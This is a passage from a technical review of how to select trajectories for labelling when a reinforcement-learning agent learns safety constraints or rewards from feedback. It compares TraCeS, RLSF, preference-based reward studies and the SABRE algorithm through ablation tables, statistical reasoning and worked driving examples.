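| Hopper | 1,293 (210) | 1,426 (123) | 31.1 (22.7) | 18.0 (4.7) |
| Walker2d | 1,361 (386) | 1,657 (227) | 18.9 (5.9) | 22.6 (8.1) |
| AntRun | 459 (39) | 494 (63) | 24.6 (4.1) | 23.0 (4.0) |
| BallRun | 402 (56) | 414 (35) | 30.8 (6.1) | 24.3 (2.8) |
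| CarRun | 559 (6) | 566 (6) | 20.0 (4.0) | 21.4 (4.8) |
| DroneRun | 411 (22) | 423 (12) | 10.2 (7.7) | 7.8 (8.1) |

With CV selection, the average cost stayed within the limit on all 12 tasks, whereas with random selection it exceeded the limit on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and on BallRun, a rolling ball. CV selection also led to more reward on ten of them, although random selection led to a lower cost on five.

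A lower cost is no advantage in itself once a policy is within the limit, but cost affects how to read the rewards, because a policy can often earn more by using more of its cost allowance. CV selection earned more reward than random selection on ten tasks. Its cost was higher on four of them (PointCircle1, CarCircle2, Walker2d and CarRun) and lower on the other six. Random selection had a higher reward and a lower cost on one task, PointCircle2.

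Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. On Hopper, the costs under random selection vary so much that their average has a standard error of about 8, and the true average could well be below 25. Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take around 25 runs per version. The BallRun result is stronger evidence, since a cost gap that large would arise only about 2% of the time if the two rules were equally safe. But the table contains 24 comparisons, and about one should pass the usual 5% test by chance. The two that pass are the cost on BallRun and the reward on CarRun, where the gain is 1.3%.

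The consistency across tasks is slightly stronger evidence. If neither rule were better, one of them would earn more reward than the other on at least ten of the 12 tasks only about 4% of the time. The ablation therefore supports a small gain in reward and perhaps a safer policy on one or two tasks.

Other design choices had larger effects on some tasks. When Low and colleagues raised the cap on each step's surrogate cost from 7 to 10, the average reward on Ant rose by 396, compared with 24 from CV selection. Labelling a prefix every 100 steps instead of every 20 raised that reward by 281, even though the estimator had about a fifth as many labels.

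Low and colleagues suggest that selection matters on Hopper and BallRun because early rollouts there can contain large, concentrated violations. In their curves for these two tasks, training is steadier with CV selection and the cost falls below the limit sooner. Their explanation is plausible but need not involve uncertainty, because CV selection would favour trajectories with concentrated violations even if the estimator were equally unsure about every step. If the ablation were repeated with the same $\sigma$ for all steps, only the concentration of cost would affect the ranking, and the results would show whether the estimated spread contributes anything.

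### Constraints: entropy, novelty and timing in RLSF

Chirra and colleagues ran a similar comparison with RLSF. They compared novelty sampling with four combinations: random sampling and average entropy, each with the uniform and the falling schedule. Novelty sampling used about 1,950 labelled trajectories on average, and the other methods had a budget of 2,000. Entropy did better than random sampling, and novelty did better than all four combinations. Each method had only three training runs. The paper gives learning curves but no table of final values, so the size of the gains is hard to judge.

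It is a little surprising that entropy works well, because averaging it over a trajectory can hide a single decisive step. This may be because RLSF assigns costs using a cutoff of one half. If many steps in a trajectory have estimated probabilities near that cutoff, labelling the trajectory can change the cost of all of them.

It is unclear how much of novelty sampling's advantage comes from its choice of trajectories, because it also uses more of its labels early in training. The advantage of the falling schedule over the uniform one shows that timing alone affects the result. Chirra and colleagues could have isolated the effect of the choice by comparing novelty sampling with random sampling that used the same number of labels in each round. A similar uncertainty applies to the TraCeS ablation, because Low and colleagues fixed the total number of labels but do not report when each version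 used them.

Low and colleagues also compared TraCeS with RLSF as complete methods. Because the two differ in their estimators, their assumptions about the threshold and the number of labels, that comparison cannot show whether the CV or novelty is the better score.

### Rewards for simulated robots and games

Reward learning offers more comparisons, but it is a different task, because a reward model does not have to find where a limit lies.

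In the earliest of these comparisons, Christiano and colleagues (2017) replaced their ensemble's choice of queries with random queries, using 700 labels per run on simulated robots and 5,500 on Atari games. A program answered the queries from the true reward. They report that selection by disagreement made performance worse on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, read the same experiments more favourably, as showing better use of labels on about three quarters of the tasks, which can be true even if selection hurt performance on some of the others. The results are again learning curves, from five runs per robot task and three per game.

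Christiano and colleagues also tested making all the queries at the beginning of training. The reward predictor then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. The researchers highlight this failure but barely discuss random queries, which suggests that querying throughout training mattered more than querying the most disputed clips.

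In 2021, Lee and colleagues compared rules for selecting queries when learning a reward, with ten runs per rule, on a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. They used PEBBLE, an algorithm that first trains the policy to visit varied states and then learns a reward from comparisons. Selecting queries by ensemble disagreement or by the entropy of a single predictor led to higher returns than random sampling. Coverage methods, which spread the queries out, did no better than random sampling and took longer to compute.

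One of their simulated teachers could also answer that two segments were equally good. The uncertainty rules received more ties than the other rules and still led to higher returns. A tie is informative for a reward model because it rates the two segments as equal. Constraint learning may benefit less from borderline queries, because a labeller who must accept or reject each trajectory has no equivalent of a tie.

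In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues found no large gain from changing the labelling schedule in most of their environments, whereas a falling schedule helped in RLSF. The two results may not conflict, because B-Pref's falling schedule only doubled the number of queries in the first round, while a $1/t$ schedule over 40 rounds increases it more than ninefold.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, chose queries from fixed collections of recorded trajectories, so a changing policy did not affect which trajectories were available. They learned a reward from the answers and then trained a policy on the same recordings. Averaged over three runs, choosing queries by ensemble disagreement led to a better policy than random sampling on 14 of 16 collections.

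That count overstates the evidence, as another of their experiments shows. When they set every reward to zero or to a constant, the policies trained on many of the collections did about as well as with the true reward. A better reward model can hardly improve the policy on such data. The largest gain from disagreement, a score of 176 against 104 for random sampling, came from recordings of an expert running robot, where a constant reward had worked better than the true one. Shin and colleagues therefore focus on five collections on which the reward clearly mattered. In their scores, 100 is the performance with the true reward and 0 that of a random policy:

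| Collection | Random sampling | Ensemble disagreement | Dropout disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 52.6 |
| Running robot, random movements | 96.1 | 113.7 | 84.4 |
| Merging traffic | 110.1 | 89.0 | 86.2 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 48.5 |

Ensemble disagreement did better than random sampling on four of the five collections. (The figure in the paper's discussion is all five, but in its table random sampling is ahead on merging traffic.) Dropout is a substitute for an ensemble that needs less computation. It switches off random parts of a single network, and the variation between repeated predictions measures uncertainty. Choosing queries by dropout disagreement did worse than random sampling on four of the five collections, and on 11 of all 16.

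Shin and colleagues also ran a study with six people, who each answered 100 random queries about the medium maze. The selection rules then chose from those answers, and ensemble disagreement again did best. This is one of the few comparisons with labels from people.

*LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) suggests a smaller benefit. The researchers learn a separate reward model for each of several teachers with different preferences, and train a set of policies that balance those preferences. They choose the pairs of segments at random and report that choosing by entropy gives only a modest gain. The pairs come from an initial phase in which the policy seeks out unfamiliar states. A random sample from such a varied pool may already cover most of what the reward models need, leaving little for a selection rule to add.

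### Rewards for language models

In 2022, Gleave and Irving tested selection by uncertainty on language models. Their reward model had to predict which of two summaries of a Reddit post a person would prefer. It had 417 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, so their result may not hold for today's models.

The experiments began with about 93,000 comparisons that people had already labelled, with the labels hidden. At each step, the program drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that scored highest, until it had revealed 4,096 labels. One score was highest for the comparison on which the model was least confident, and another for the comparison with the most variance across an ensemble. A third method, Thompson sampling, picked a member of the ensemble at random and chose the comparison for which that member predicted the highest reward. Over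 five runs, none of the three methods was significantly better than random sampling. The same was true with a budget of 1,024 labels.

Gleave and Irving then examined the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a model on all the human labels and used it as an artificial labeller, so they knew the exact probability of each answer. They trained ensembles on some of these answers and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual prediction error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 for an ensemble of three and at most 0.36 for one of 42. A correlation of 1 would mean that disagreement ordered the comparisons exactly by error, and 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

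Gleave and Irving conclude that the poor estimates largely explain why selection failed. All members of the ensemble started from the same pretrained language model and differed at first only in their final layer, so they probably remained too similar to disagree where they should. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately, although this would lose some of the benefit of a single large one.

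A correlation of 0.25 to 0.36 between disagreement and error should still have had some effect. If both are normally distributed, the comparison with the most disagreement out of 16 random ones would have an error about half a standard deviation above average. The selected comparisons were therefore probably harder than average for the model, but labelling them made no visible difference.

The task may be part of the reason, because people often disagree about which summary is better, and a single label is therefore weak evidence of the underlying preference. Selecting by a single model's confidence is especially likely to pick comparisons on which people are also almost evenly split. A model of the same size trained on the full set of comparisons agreed with the human labels only 61.8% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The confidence interval was ±3 percentage points, so a gain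 of one or two points from selection could easily have gone unnoticed.

Gleave and Irving also consider that most comparisons in the pool may have been about equally informative, in which case no selection rule could do much better than random sampling. To check this, they propose choosing the labels that most improve accuracy on held-out data, which would estimate the best any rule could achieve. The same test would be useful for constraints.

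### Possible explanations for the mixed results

**Poor uncertainty estimates.** Shin and colleagues' comparison of ensembles and dropout is the clearest evidence for this explanation. Both methods used the same collections, number of queries and disagreement rule, yet one usually beat random sampling and the other usually lost to it. However, the reward model also changed, from several networks to one network with dropout, so some of the difference may come from how well each model learned from its labels.

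Nobody has shown that the same explanation applies to TraCeS. Low and colleagues could test it by measuring how well the CV predicts the estimator's errors, as Gleave and Irving did for ensembles. This would be easy because the simulators supply the true cost of every trajectory. A weak correlation between the CV and the errors on the tasks where selection made no difference, and a stronger one on Hopper and BallRun, would support the explanation.

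An estimator trained on a handful of labels can be confident and wrong, and selecting by its scores then puts the next labels on the wrong trajectories. Lewis and Gale saw a version of this problem when their first examples were unrepresentative. But in the two mazes, Shin and colleagues began with five random comparisons, and ensemble disagreement still did better than random sampling.

The TraCeS ablation started from pretrained estimators, and the tests of TraCeS without pretraining used only CV selection, so neither shows how CV selection compares with random sampling when the estimator is untrained. An untrained estimator's values of $\sigma_t$ are arbitrary, so random sampling might do relatively well at first. Adding a version with random selection to the tests without pretraining would check this directly.

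Random sampling suffices when the budget is large enough, because any reasonable rule will then cover everything that matters. The budget of 1,000 trajectories in the TraCeS ablation is larger than it looks, because each trajectory supplied up to 50 prefix labels. However, the estimator could still benefit from more. When Low and colleagues let TraCeS use as many labels as its rule selected, the average reward was higher than with the 1,000-trajectory budget on all 12 tasks.

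The number of labelled trajectories often mattered more than how they were chosen. On Ant, CV selection added 24 to the reward at a budget of 1,000, while labelling about 3,700 more trajectories added 363. The gap was smaller on Hopper, where CV selection added 134 and labelling about 2,000 more trajectories added 184. An engineer who could easily get more labels would usually gain more from them than from a better selection rule, at least on tasks like Ant.

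The reward experiments do not settle the question either. Shin and colleagues found gains with as few as ten comparisons in the U-shaped maze, which fits the idea that selection helps most when labels are very scarce. But Gleave and Irving found no gain at either of their budgets, one of which was four times the other. For constraints, the most informative experiment would compare CV and random selection at budgets of, say, 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 trajectories. Low and colleagues used a budget of 100 in their test with a human labeller, but they did not test random selection there.

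Selection should help most when violations are so rare that a random sample misses them, like the positive examples in Lewis and Gale's newswire experiment. With a budget of 1,000 trajectories, however, a random sample will contain about ten violations even if only one trajectory in 100 violates the constraint. The final policies had an average cost above half the limit on all but one of the tasks in the TraCeS ablation, so violations were probably common enough for a random sample to include many.

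Low and colleagues do not report how often violations occurred among the candidates for labelling, so the benefit of selection cannot be compared with the rarity of violations. They explain the results on Hopper and BallRun by the size and concentration of violations rather than their rarity. They also suggest that random trajectories were already informative enough on most of the other tasks.

Violations might also be common overall but include some rare kinds. The benchmarks test this poorly because each constraint depends on something simple, such as a robot's speed or position, whereas a constraint on driving covers many kinds of violation. Selection by uncertainty might therefore be more useful in driving than on these benchmarks, but it would need a score that reflects which differences matter.

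If a batch wastes many labels on near-identical queries, choosing more varied queries should help. Lee and colleagues tested a hybrid rule that picks varied queries from a shortlist of uncertain ones. On the four-legged walking task, it did worse than uncertainty alone, so redundancy was probably not the main problem there. Their rules chose from a random batch of all past experience, which would already have limited the number of near-identical queries.

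The other reward experiments suggest the same thing. Gleave and Irving chose each query from a fresh random draw of 16, which makes near-copies unlikely, and still found no gain. Shin and colleagues refitted their model after every query in the mazes and after every ten queries for the running robot, and selecting by disagreement beat random sampling by 15 to 18 points in all three cases. Redundancy could be worse in TraCeS, where the whole pool comes from recent versions of one policy and the estimator learns from new labels only in batches. Low and colleagues could test this by retraining after fewer labels, or by adding a rule that skips trajectories similar to those already chosen.

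Another explanation is that uncertain trajectories may come from behaviour the current policy no longer produces, so labelling them improves the estimator where its accuracy no longer helps the policy.

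## Labelling only the trajectories the policy produces in its own training

If labels help only where the current policy goes, the obvious trajectories to label are the ones it already produces in training. TraCeS and RLSF both use these. Collecting them takes little or no extra work, and they change as the policy changes. But the estimator influences where the policy goes, so its errors affect which trajectories are available to label.

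### Where the labelled trajectories come from

TraCeS selects trajectories to label from the rollouts it collects during training and also uses to update the policy. Low and colleagues contrast this with RLSF, which they say samples its trajectories in a separate evaluation environment. Chirra and colleagues mention no second environment in the RLSF paper. They label some of the current policy's trajectories and then update the policy on the same ones. Low and colleagues ran RLSF from its published code, which may differ from the paper.

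The discrepancy matters little here, because an evaluation environment is normally another copy of the simulator with the same policy acting in it. Separate runs need extra simulation, and they may be less varied than training rollouts if the policy takes its most likely action at each step instead of sampling one. Either way, every new trajectory the labeller sees comes from the current policy.

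### Errors that the policy avoids and errors that it visits

Chirra and colleagues describe a feedback loop between the estimated cost and the data. If the estimator puts the cost of a region too high, the policy avoids the region, and nobody labels the trajectories that would correct the estimate. If the estimate is too low, the policy enters the region, the labeller rejects some of the resulting trajectories, and the estimate rises. Similarly, a bank that lends only to applicants it expects to repay finds out which of its loans go bad, but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid.

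The argument that overestimates persist has four premises, and each can fail:

1. **The estimator overestimates the cost of some place.** This is likely in RLSF, where harmless steps inherit the rejection of their segment.
2. **The policy responds by avoiding the place.** It has a reason to do so only while the estimated cost counts against it. If the average estimated cost stays below the threshold, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the policy can use the place freely. With a threshold of zero, as in all the environments where RLSF used whole-trajectory labels, the average can never be below the threshold, so $\lambda$ never falls.
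3. **The place then disappears from the candidate pool.** Policies act with some randomness, so they sometimes return. If one unusual action with a probability of 1% is enough to get there, about ten trajectories in 1,000 will contain the place. If it takes five unusual actions in a row, each with a probability of 10%, only one trajectory in 100,000 will.
4. **Without labels from the place, the estimate stays wrong.** A neural network generalises, so labels from similar places may correct it. This is least likely when the place differs from everything the policy still visits.

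A small example shows the loop at work. A car can take two routes to its destination, both of them safe. The fast one earns a reward of 10 and the slow one 8. Early in training the car drives badly everywhere. It takes the fast route in four rollouts, and the labeller rejects three of them because the car tailgated before it reached the junction. Each step on the fast route has now occurred in one accepted rollout and three rejected ones, so RLSF estimates

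$$p^*=\frac{1}{1+3}=0.25$$

This is below one half, so every step on the fast route gets a cost of 1. With a threshold of zero, the policy switches to the slow route and loses 2 units of reward on every drive.

Two more accepted rollouts would correct the error, because $p^*$ would rise to $3/6=0.5$ and RLSF assigns a cost only when $p^*$ is below one half. Later in training the car no longer tailgates, so the labeller would accept almost any drive on the fast route, but the car has stopped taking that route. Chirra and colleagues expect such misclassifications to become rarer as data accumulate, but in this example the data accumulate only on the slow route.

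Even if the car took the fast route again by chance, RLSF's novelty sampling would probably treat the drive as familiar and leave it unlabelled.

TraCeS may handle the same four labels better. Its loss applies to the whole rollout, so it can learn from the one accepted drive that the fast route is acceptable, and attribute the three rejections to the tailgating. If the labeller had rejected all four drives, TraCeS would lack that evidence, and the policy could stop taking the route, as it does under RLSF.

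### The evidence from a smaller buffer

The experimental evidence for the loop comes from an ablation in which Chirra and colleagues varied how much labelled data RLSF keeps for refitting its estimator. When the buffer held only 100,000 steps, or about two rounds of data collection, the policy became overly conservative. They hypothesise that discarding old labels makes the estimator forget what it had learned about unsafe regions, and that the feedback loop then corrects the resulting underestimates but leaves the overestimates in place. They report the ablation results only in a figure.

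Forgetting alone could produce errors in either direction, so the loop would explain why the policy becomes cautious. Suppose that in each round forgetting leads the estimator to assign a cost to 10% of the safe regions the policy still uses, and the policy never returns to them. After ten rounds, it would use only about 35% of the original regions. An equal number of underestimates would do less lasting damage, because the policy would visit those regions and the labeller would reject the trajectories.

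The ablation cannot separate the two causes, since a small buffer triggers both. A more direct test would use the simulator's true costs. After each round, the researchers could list the safe states that the estimator assigns a cost, then record whether the policy revisits them and how long each error lasts. If the loop matters, errors should last much longer in states the policy avoids than in states it still visits.

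### A confident mistake that selection leaves unlabelled

Underestimates are corrected only if someone labels the trajectories in which they occur. Random sampling makes this very likely once the policy relies on the error, but selecting by uncertainty can leave those trajectories unlabelled.

Suppose the car discovers a third route that uses the hard shoulder and earns a reward of 12. Any passenger would reject it. The estimator was trained only on labelled drives in ordinary lanes, and every member of an ensemble predicts a violation probability of 0.02. Soon 80 of every 100 rollouts use the hard shoulder. The estimator is less certain about the other 20, which contain various manoeuvres. The budget is 20 labels per round.

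A random sample would include about 16 drives on the hard shoulder, and the labeller would reject them all. Selection by entropy or by ensemble disagreement would choose the other 20 rollouts and leave every drive on the hard shoulder unlabelled, so checking the estimator against the labelled data would not reveal the error. If all 100 rollouts eventually used the hard shoulder, a rule that always labels the top 20 would label 20 of them, but a rule that also requires the score to exceed a cutoff might label none.

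Training makes violations that the cost estimator misses more common among the policy's trajectories than among drives in general. It moves the policy towards trajectories with high reward and low estimated cost, which include missed violations that earn high reward.

This case is an inference from how the scores work, and neither Chirra and colleagues nor Low and colleagues test it. Novelty sampling would select the first few drives on the hard shoulder, provided the recorded state distinguishes it from a lane. The CV does not depend on the overall level of cost, so it could rank such a drive high or low. In the TraCeS ablation, CV selection kept the average true cost within the limit on all 12 tasks, so the problem did not visibly arise there. However, those constraints were simple, and the estimators had already trained on other data.

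Reserving a few labels for random rollouts would be an easy precaution, and it would expose an error sooner the more the policy exploited it. If four of the 20 labels were random, they would include a drive on the hard shoulder in more than 99% of rounds. If only five of every 100 rollouts used the hard shoulder, the random labels would include one of them about 19% of the time in a single round and about 88% of the time over ten rounds.

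### What the guarantees cover

The formal results for both methods depend on where the labels come from. Low and colleagues argue that the estimator's predictions can be used in place of labels, but their argument holds only if the predictions are accurate on the current policy's trajectories, and it does not cover any other policy.

Every update changes the policy. Let $\Psi(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and let $\hat p_\tau$ be the predicted probability that it is acceptable. A standard inequality limits how much the average error can grow when policy $\pi$ becomes $\pi'$:

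$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi'}\big|\Psi(\tau)-\hat p_\tau\big|\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big|\Psi(\tau)-\hat p_\tau\big|+D(\pi,\pi')$$

$D(\pi,\pi')$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of trajectories. If the average error was 0.03 and the distance is 0.2, the new error could be as high as 0.23. Small changes add up over a long trajectory. If two policies choose different actions in 0.1% of steps, up to 63% of their 1,000-step trajectories could differ. Most of those differences would not affect safety, but the bound allows for the possibility that they do. This is a reason to keep labelling as the policy changes.

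Labelling during training does not guarantee the condition either. TraCeS refits its estimator on data that include rollouts from older policies, and the new rollouts it adds are those with the highest CV. Only a random holdout would therefore show whether the predictions are accurate for the current policy.

RLSF's guarantee assumes that the labelled data contain every state and action, because $p^*$ is otherwise zero divided by zero. The neural network still outputs a number for an unlabelled step, but that number can be too high or too low, so RLSF can underestimate the cost of an unsafe step. The proof rules this out only for labelled steps. Novelty sampling helps by sending new states to the labeller, but its count ignores actions. If the car has often braked gently in a certain state and then swerves there for the first time, the state does not count as new, and the labeller may never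 see the swerve.

Labels for the steps that a single final policy takes would be enough to certify it. Showing that no better acceptable policy exists is harder, because it requires accurate estimates for routes the policy does not use.

### Changed environments and new policies

The gaps in the labelled data matter more when something forces the policy to change. Suppose roadworks close the slow route in the earlier example. The estimator still assigns a cost to the fast route based on four drives early in training. If the estimator rates a long detour worth 3 as safe, the policy may take it even though the fast route is safe and worth 10.

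Training a new policy against a frozen estimator creates a different risk, because no new labels arrive to correct the estimator's underestimates. A new policy that discovers the hard shoulder can use it indefinitely.

When Chirra and colleagues reused a learned cost function for a four-legged robot, they kept it fixed. They had left the robot's own readings, such as acceleration and velocity, out of the estimator's inputs so that the cost would depend only on the surroundings. In the task of circling between two boundaries, the robot earned an average reward of 2.00 and violated the constraint in 0.18% of steps with the transferred cost, compared with 2.69 and 0.63% with the true cost. An overestimated cost would produce this combination of less reward and fewer violations, although these are averages of only three runs. The test changed the robot's body but kept the boundaries and the sensors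 that detect them, so it reveals little about new kinds of situation.

Data from outside the policy's own training can have gaps too. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints*, gave a learner 40 safe human demonstrations of each task and no accept-or-reject labels. A classifier estimates whether a state resembles those in the demonstrations, and the policy receives a penalty for states that do not. They warn that the policy can become too cautious or too bold in states that the demonstrations cover poorly.

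In one navigation task, the learned policy had an average cost of 34, compared with 49 for a policy trained without any constraint and zero for the human demonstrators. It also earned less than half the demonstrators' reward. Demonstrations without violations show what is acceptable, but not how far a driver can depart from them before violating a constraint. Labels on the policy's own attempts would supply some of that information.

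### Retained labels and pretraining

TraCeS and RLSF both keep old labels and refit the estimator on old and new ones together. The buffer ablation suggests that this protects against forgetting, but it cannot supply labels for places that no policy visited. Keeping old labels can also preserve an error. On the fast route, the three early rejections make the estimate wrong, and they affect every refit while RLSF keeps them in the buffer.

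Old labels also lose their value if the labeller's standards change. Low and colleagues assume that the labelling rule stays reasonably consistent throughout training, and they give operators who become stricter as an example of how this assumption could fail. A drive accepted in the first week might be rejected in the tenth, and the buffer would then contain contradictory labels for similar drives.

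Pretraining adds labels from other sources before the loop begins. Low and colleagues pretrained the estimators for both TraCeS and RLSF in their main experiments, so the comparison does not show how either method performs with labels from only its own rollouts. The table compares TraCeS with a pretrained estimator and with a randomly initialised one, on the four tasks where they tested both. It gives averages, with standard deviations between runs in brackets.

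| Task | Reward, pretrained | Reward, random start | Cost, pretrained | Cost, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,885 (12) | 2,655 (201) | 19.5 (5.3) | 17.7 (2.7) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,373 (273) | 1,935 (439) | 22.4 (5.3) | 22.9 (2.7) |
| AntRun | 591 (32) | 500 (36) | 21.4 (1.9) | 23.5 (1.9) |
| CarRun | 568 (9) | 559 (17) | 23.3 (1.1) | 22.3 (3.4) |

Without pretraining, the average cost stayed below the limit of 25 on all four tasks, so pretraining is not essential for safety on these benchmarks. The reward was lower by 8% on Ant, 18% on HalfCheetah, 15% on AntRun and 2% on CarRun. Only the difference on CarRun is small enough to be easily explained by chance.

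Low and colleagues attribute the weaker performance to noisier cost estimates early in training. Lasting overestimates could also contribute, but a policy that was merely too cautious would usually leave more of its cost allowance unused, and these policies used about as much as the pretrained ones. Longer training runs would help to distinguish the explanations, because the effect of early noise should fade, whereas a policy that had abandoned a better way of moving would keep its lower reward. These tasks are also a mild test of the loop, because a limit on speed or position leaves few separate routes to abandon.

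Christiano and colleagues took a similar precaution with rewards. Before training policies on Atari games, they pretrained the reward predictor on comparisons of clips from an untrained policy, to make the policy less likely to irreversibly learn bad behaviour from an untrained predictor. They then reduced the labelling rate in inverse proportion to the number of steps taken, as a compromise between having a good predictor at the start and adapting it to states the policy reaches later.

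A falling schedule concentrates RLSF's labels in the period when rollouts contain the most violations, which is also when safe steps are most likely to appear in rejected rollouts. It still did better than a uniform schedule in RLSF's own tests, so the benefit of early information may outweigh this drawback.

### The case for staying close to the policy

Each label used on a trajectory that the current policy would not produce leaves one fewer for the trajectories on which the next update depends. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that elaborate selection rules often do little better than random sampling because many of the queries they choose concern states that the policy no longer visits.

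They first demonstrate this in a small navigation task. An agent must cross a square from one corner to the opposite one, and the learner may make only eight comparisons between segments of five steps. Random queries and queries chosen by ensemble disagreement mostly concerned places the current policy did not reach. When the queries came only from the most recent trajectories, the agent learned the task faster.

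Hu and colleagues found the same pattern on three simulated walking and running tasks with PEBBLE, the preference-learning algorithm that Lee and colleagues had also used. They calculated that the current policy was unlikely to produce the segments PEBBLE chose. Choosing only from recent trajectories, with no other change to the algorithm, raised this likelihood and considerably improved performance. Their full method draws queries at random from the last ten trajectories in most tasks. With 100 comparisons on one walking task, it achieved an average return of 803, compared with 389 for PEBBLE with ensemble disagreement, although it also changes how the policy reuses experience and how the reward model uses each label.

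In the most relevant experiment, Hu and colleagues partly lifted the restriction. They drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole replay buffer, which also contains older trajectories, and the rest from recent ones. Performance fell on the locomotion tasks. They had considered that older experience might contain high-reward regions worth exploring, but random queries find such regions only by luck and use up labels.

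Christiano and colleagues got poor results when they collected every label at the start of training. They attribute this to the policy visiting different states as it learns, and conclude that people need to give feedback throughout training.

These results are good evidence that a learner needs labels on its policy's recent behaviour, but weaker evidence that it needs no others. The replay buffer in Hu and colleagues' experiment contains the same agent's earlier attempts, most of them from less capable policies, so the experiment compares recent trajectories with old ones. It does not test trajectories that someone has produced or chosen to correct a suspected error. Christiano and colleagues tested early labels as a replacement for later ones, so their result does not rule out using both.

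Some variety also helped in Hu and colleagues' method. They note that segments from a very small buffer tend to resemble each other, which makes comparisons less informative, so for three robot-arm tasks they used the last 30 or 60 trajectories instead of ten. They also distinguish exploration by the policy from exploration through queries. Performance suffered when they removed the part of the solver that encourages varied actions. Their labels could stay close to the policy partly because the policy itself kept trying new things.

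Query-policy misalignment cannot explain every disappointing result from selecting trajectories by uncertainty. Hu and colleagues point out that on-policy methods avoid this misalignment because their candidates come from the current policy. Christiano and colleagues used on-policy methods, and selecting by disagreement still made performance worse on some of their tasks. TraCeS also fills its pool with recent rollouts, so the small gains in its ablation probably have another cause.

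### Whether a result about rewards carries over to constraints

The same feedback loop occurs with learned rewards. A policy avoids places where the reward is underestimated, just as it avoids places where the cost is overestimated. An overestimated reward attracts the policy, which exposes the error. This loop was present in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, and concentrating the labels on recent behaviour still helped. That is an argument for doing the same with constraints, especially when labels are scarce.

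Their theoretical argument leaves room for the problem of the abandoned route, however. Suppose the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the steps that the current policy takes, and the solver's estimate of future reward adds an average error of at most $\alpha$. The average error in the policy's estimated value is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

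With $\gamma=0.99$, an average error of 0.01 per step can become an error of 1 in the total, so accuracy on the policy's own steps is valuable. But the bound applies to the current policy's value, and improving a policy requires comparing it with alternatives. If the car takes the slow route, the estimator could be right about every step, with $\epsilon$ and $\alpha$ both zero, and the car could still miss the better route.

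Local labels also give a learner less information about a constraint than about a reward. In a task where faster is better, comparing a drive at 58 km/h with one at 62 km/h shows which direction is better. If the unknown safety limit is 80 km/h, the labeller accepts both drives, and the learner cannot tell from the two labels whether the limit is 65 or 100 km/h. A learner whose policy stays well within the limit can collect thousands of acceptances without finding out where the limit is.

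The policy may still find the limit gradually if no gap separates the limit from its current behaviour. Suppose the estimator places the limit at 65 km/h. The policy speeds up to about 65, some drives randomly reach 67, and the labeller accepts them. The estimated limit rises, and the process repeats until the labeller starts rejecting drives near 80. Most of the benchmark tasks for TraCeS limit a speed or a position in this way, which may be one reason labelling only the policy's own rollouts worked well there. The policy can't reach a separate route in small steps, because the car has to commit to it at the junction.

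Errors in the reward and the cost also have different consequences. A policy corrects an underestimated cost by violating the constraint, whereas correcting an overestimated reward only wastes some time on unrewarding behaviour. Violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a real road each correction requires at least one unacceptable drive. Trajectories obtained elsewhere could make some of those drives unnecessary.

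Repeating Hu and colleagues' experiment with a constraint would address the question directly. The task should have at least two separate safe routes, and the learner could use none, 20% or 50% of its labels on trajectories from outside the current policy's range. Old rollouts of the same policy would be a poor source of these trajectories, because on the fast route they are the drives in which the car was still tailgating, and the labeller has already rejected most of them. Correcting the estimate requires drives in which a competent policy uses the abandoned route. A policy that avoids the route will rarely produce such drives unless someone designs its exploration to include them.

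## Producing trajectories for the purpose of labelling them

Once a learner abandons a safe route, its training no longer produces trajectories along that route to label, so it needs another source. If it already has a policy known to be safe, it can use it to visit places where the constraint is still in doubt. With a model of the environment, it can simulate trajectories that nobody has driven, and with a skilled demonstrator available, it can ask them to travel between chosen points.

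### SABRE: exploring where the labels leave the constraint open

In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus propose the SABRE algorithm. The labeller judges one action in one state at a time, and the policy may never take an unsafe action, even during training.

SABRE starts with a class $\mathcal F$ of candidate safety functions, each of which marks every state–action pair as safe or unsafe. Given a labelled dataset $\mathcal D$, the version space contains the candidates that agree with every label $c$:

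$$\mathcal V(\mathcal D)=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ f(s,a)=c\ \text{ for every }(s,a,c)\in\mathcal D\}$$

The region of disagreement for an action $a$ contains the states in which these remaining candidates differ about it:

$$\mathrm{RD}^a(\mathcal D)=\{s:\ f(s,a)\ne f'(s,a)\ \text{ for some } f,f'\in\mathcal V(\mathcal D)\}$$

Suppose the engineer knows that the constraint is a single speed limit, and the labeller has accepted 60 km/h and rejected 100. Any limit from 60 up to just under 100 fits both labels. A speed of 50 km/h is safe under all of these limits, but 80 is safe under only some of them. SABRE takes an action only if it is safe under every constraint that fits the labels so far. When no action qualifies, it falls back on a policy known from the start to be safe, such as having a robot vacuum cleaner stand still.

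The algorithm has an outer loop of epochs and an inner loop within each epoch:

1. At the start of an epoch, fix the set of policies that every remaining candidate considers safe.
2. Within that set, train a policy to visit states where the safety of at least one action is still open. Each such state earns a reward of 1, and the task itself earns nothing.
3. Run this policy for a batch of episodes.
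4. Ask the labeller about every open action in the states it visited, and recompute the region of disagreement.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then start a new epoch with the enlarged set of safe policies.

After the last epoch, SABRE trains a policy on the real reward, using only policies in the final safe set.

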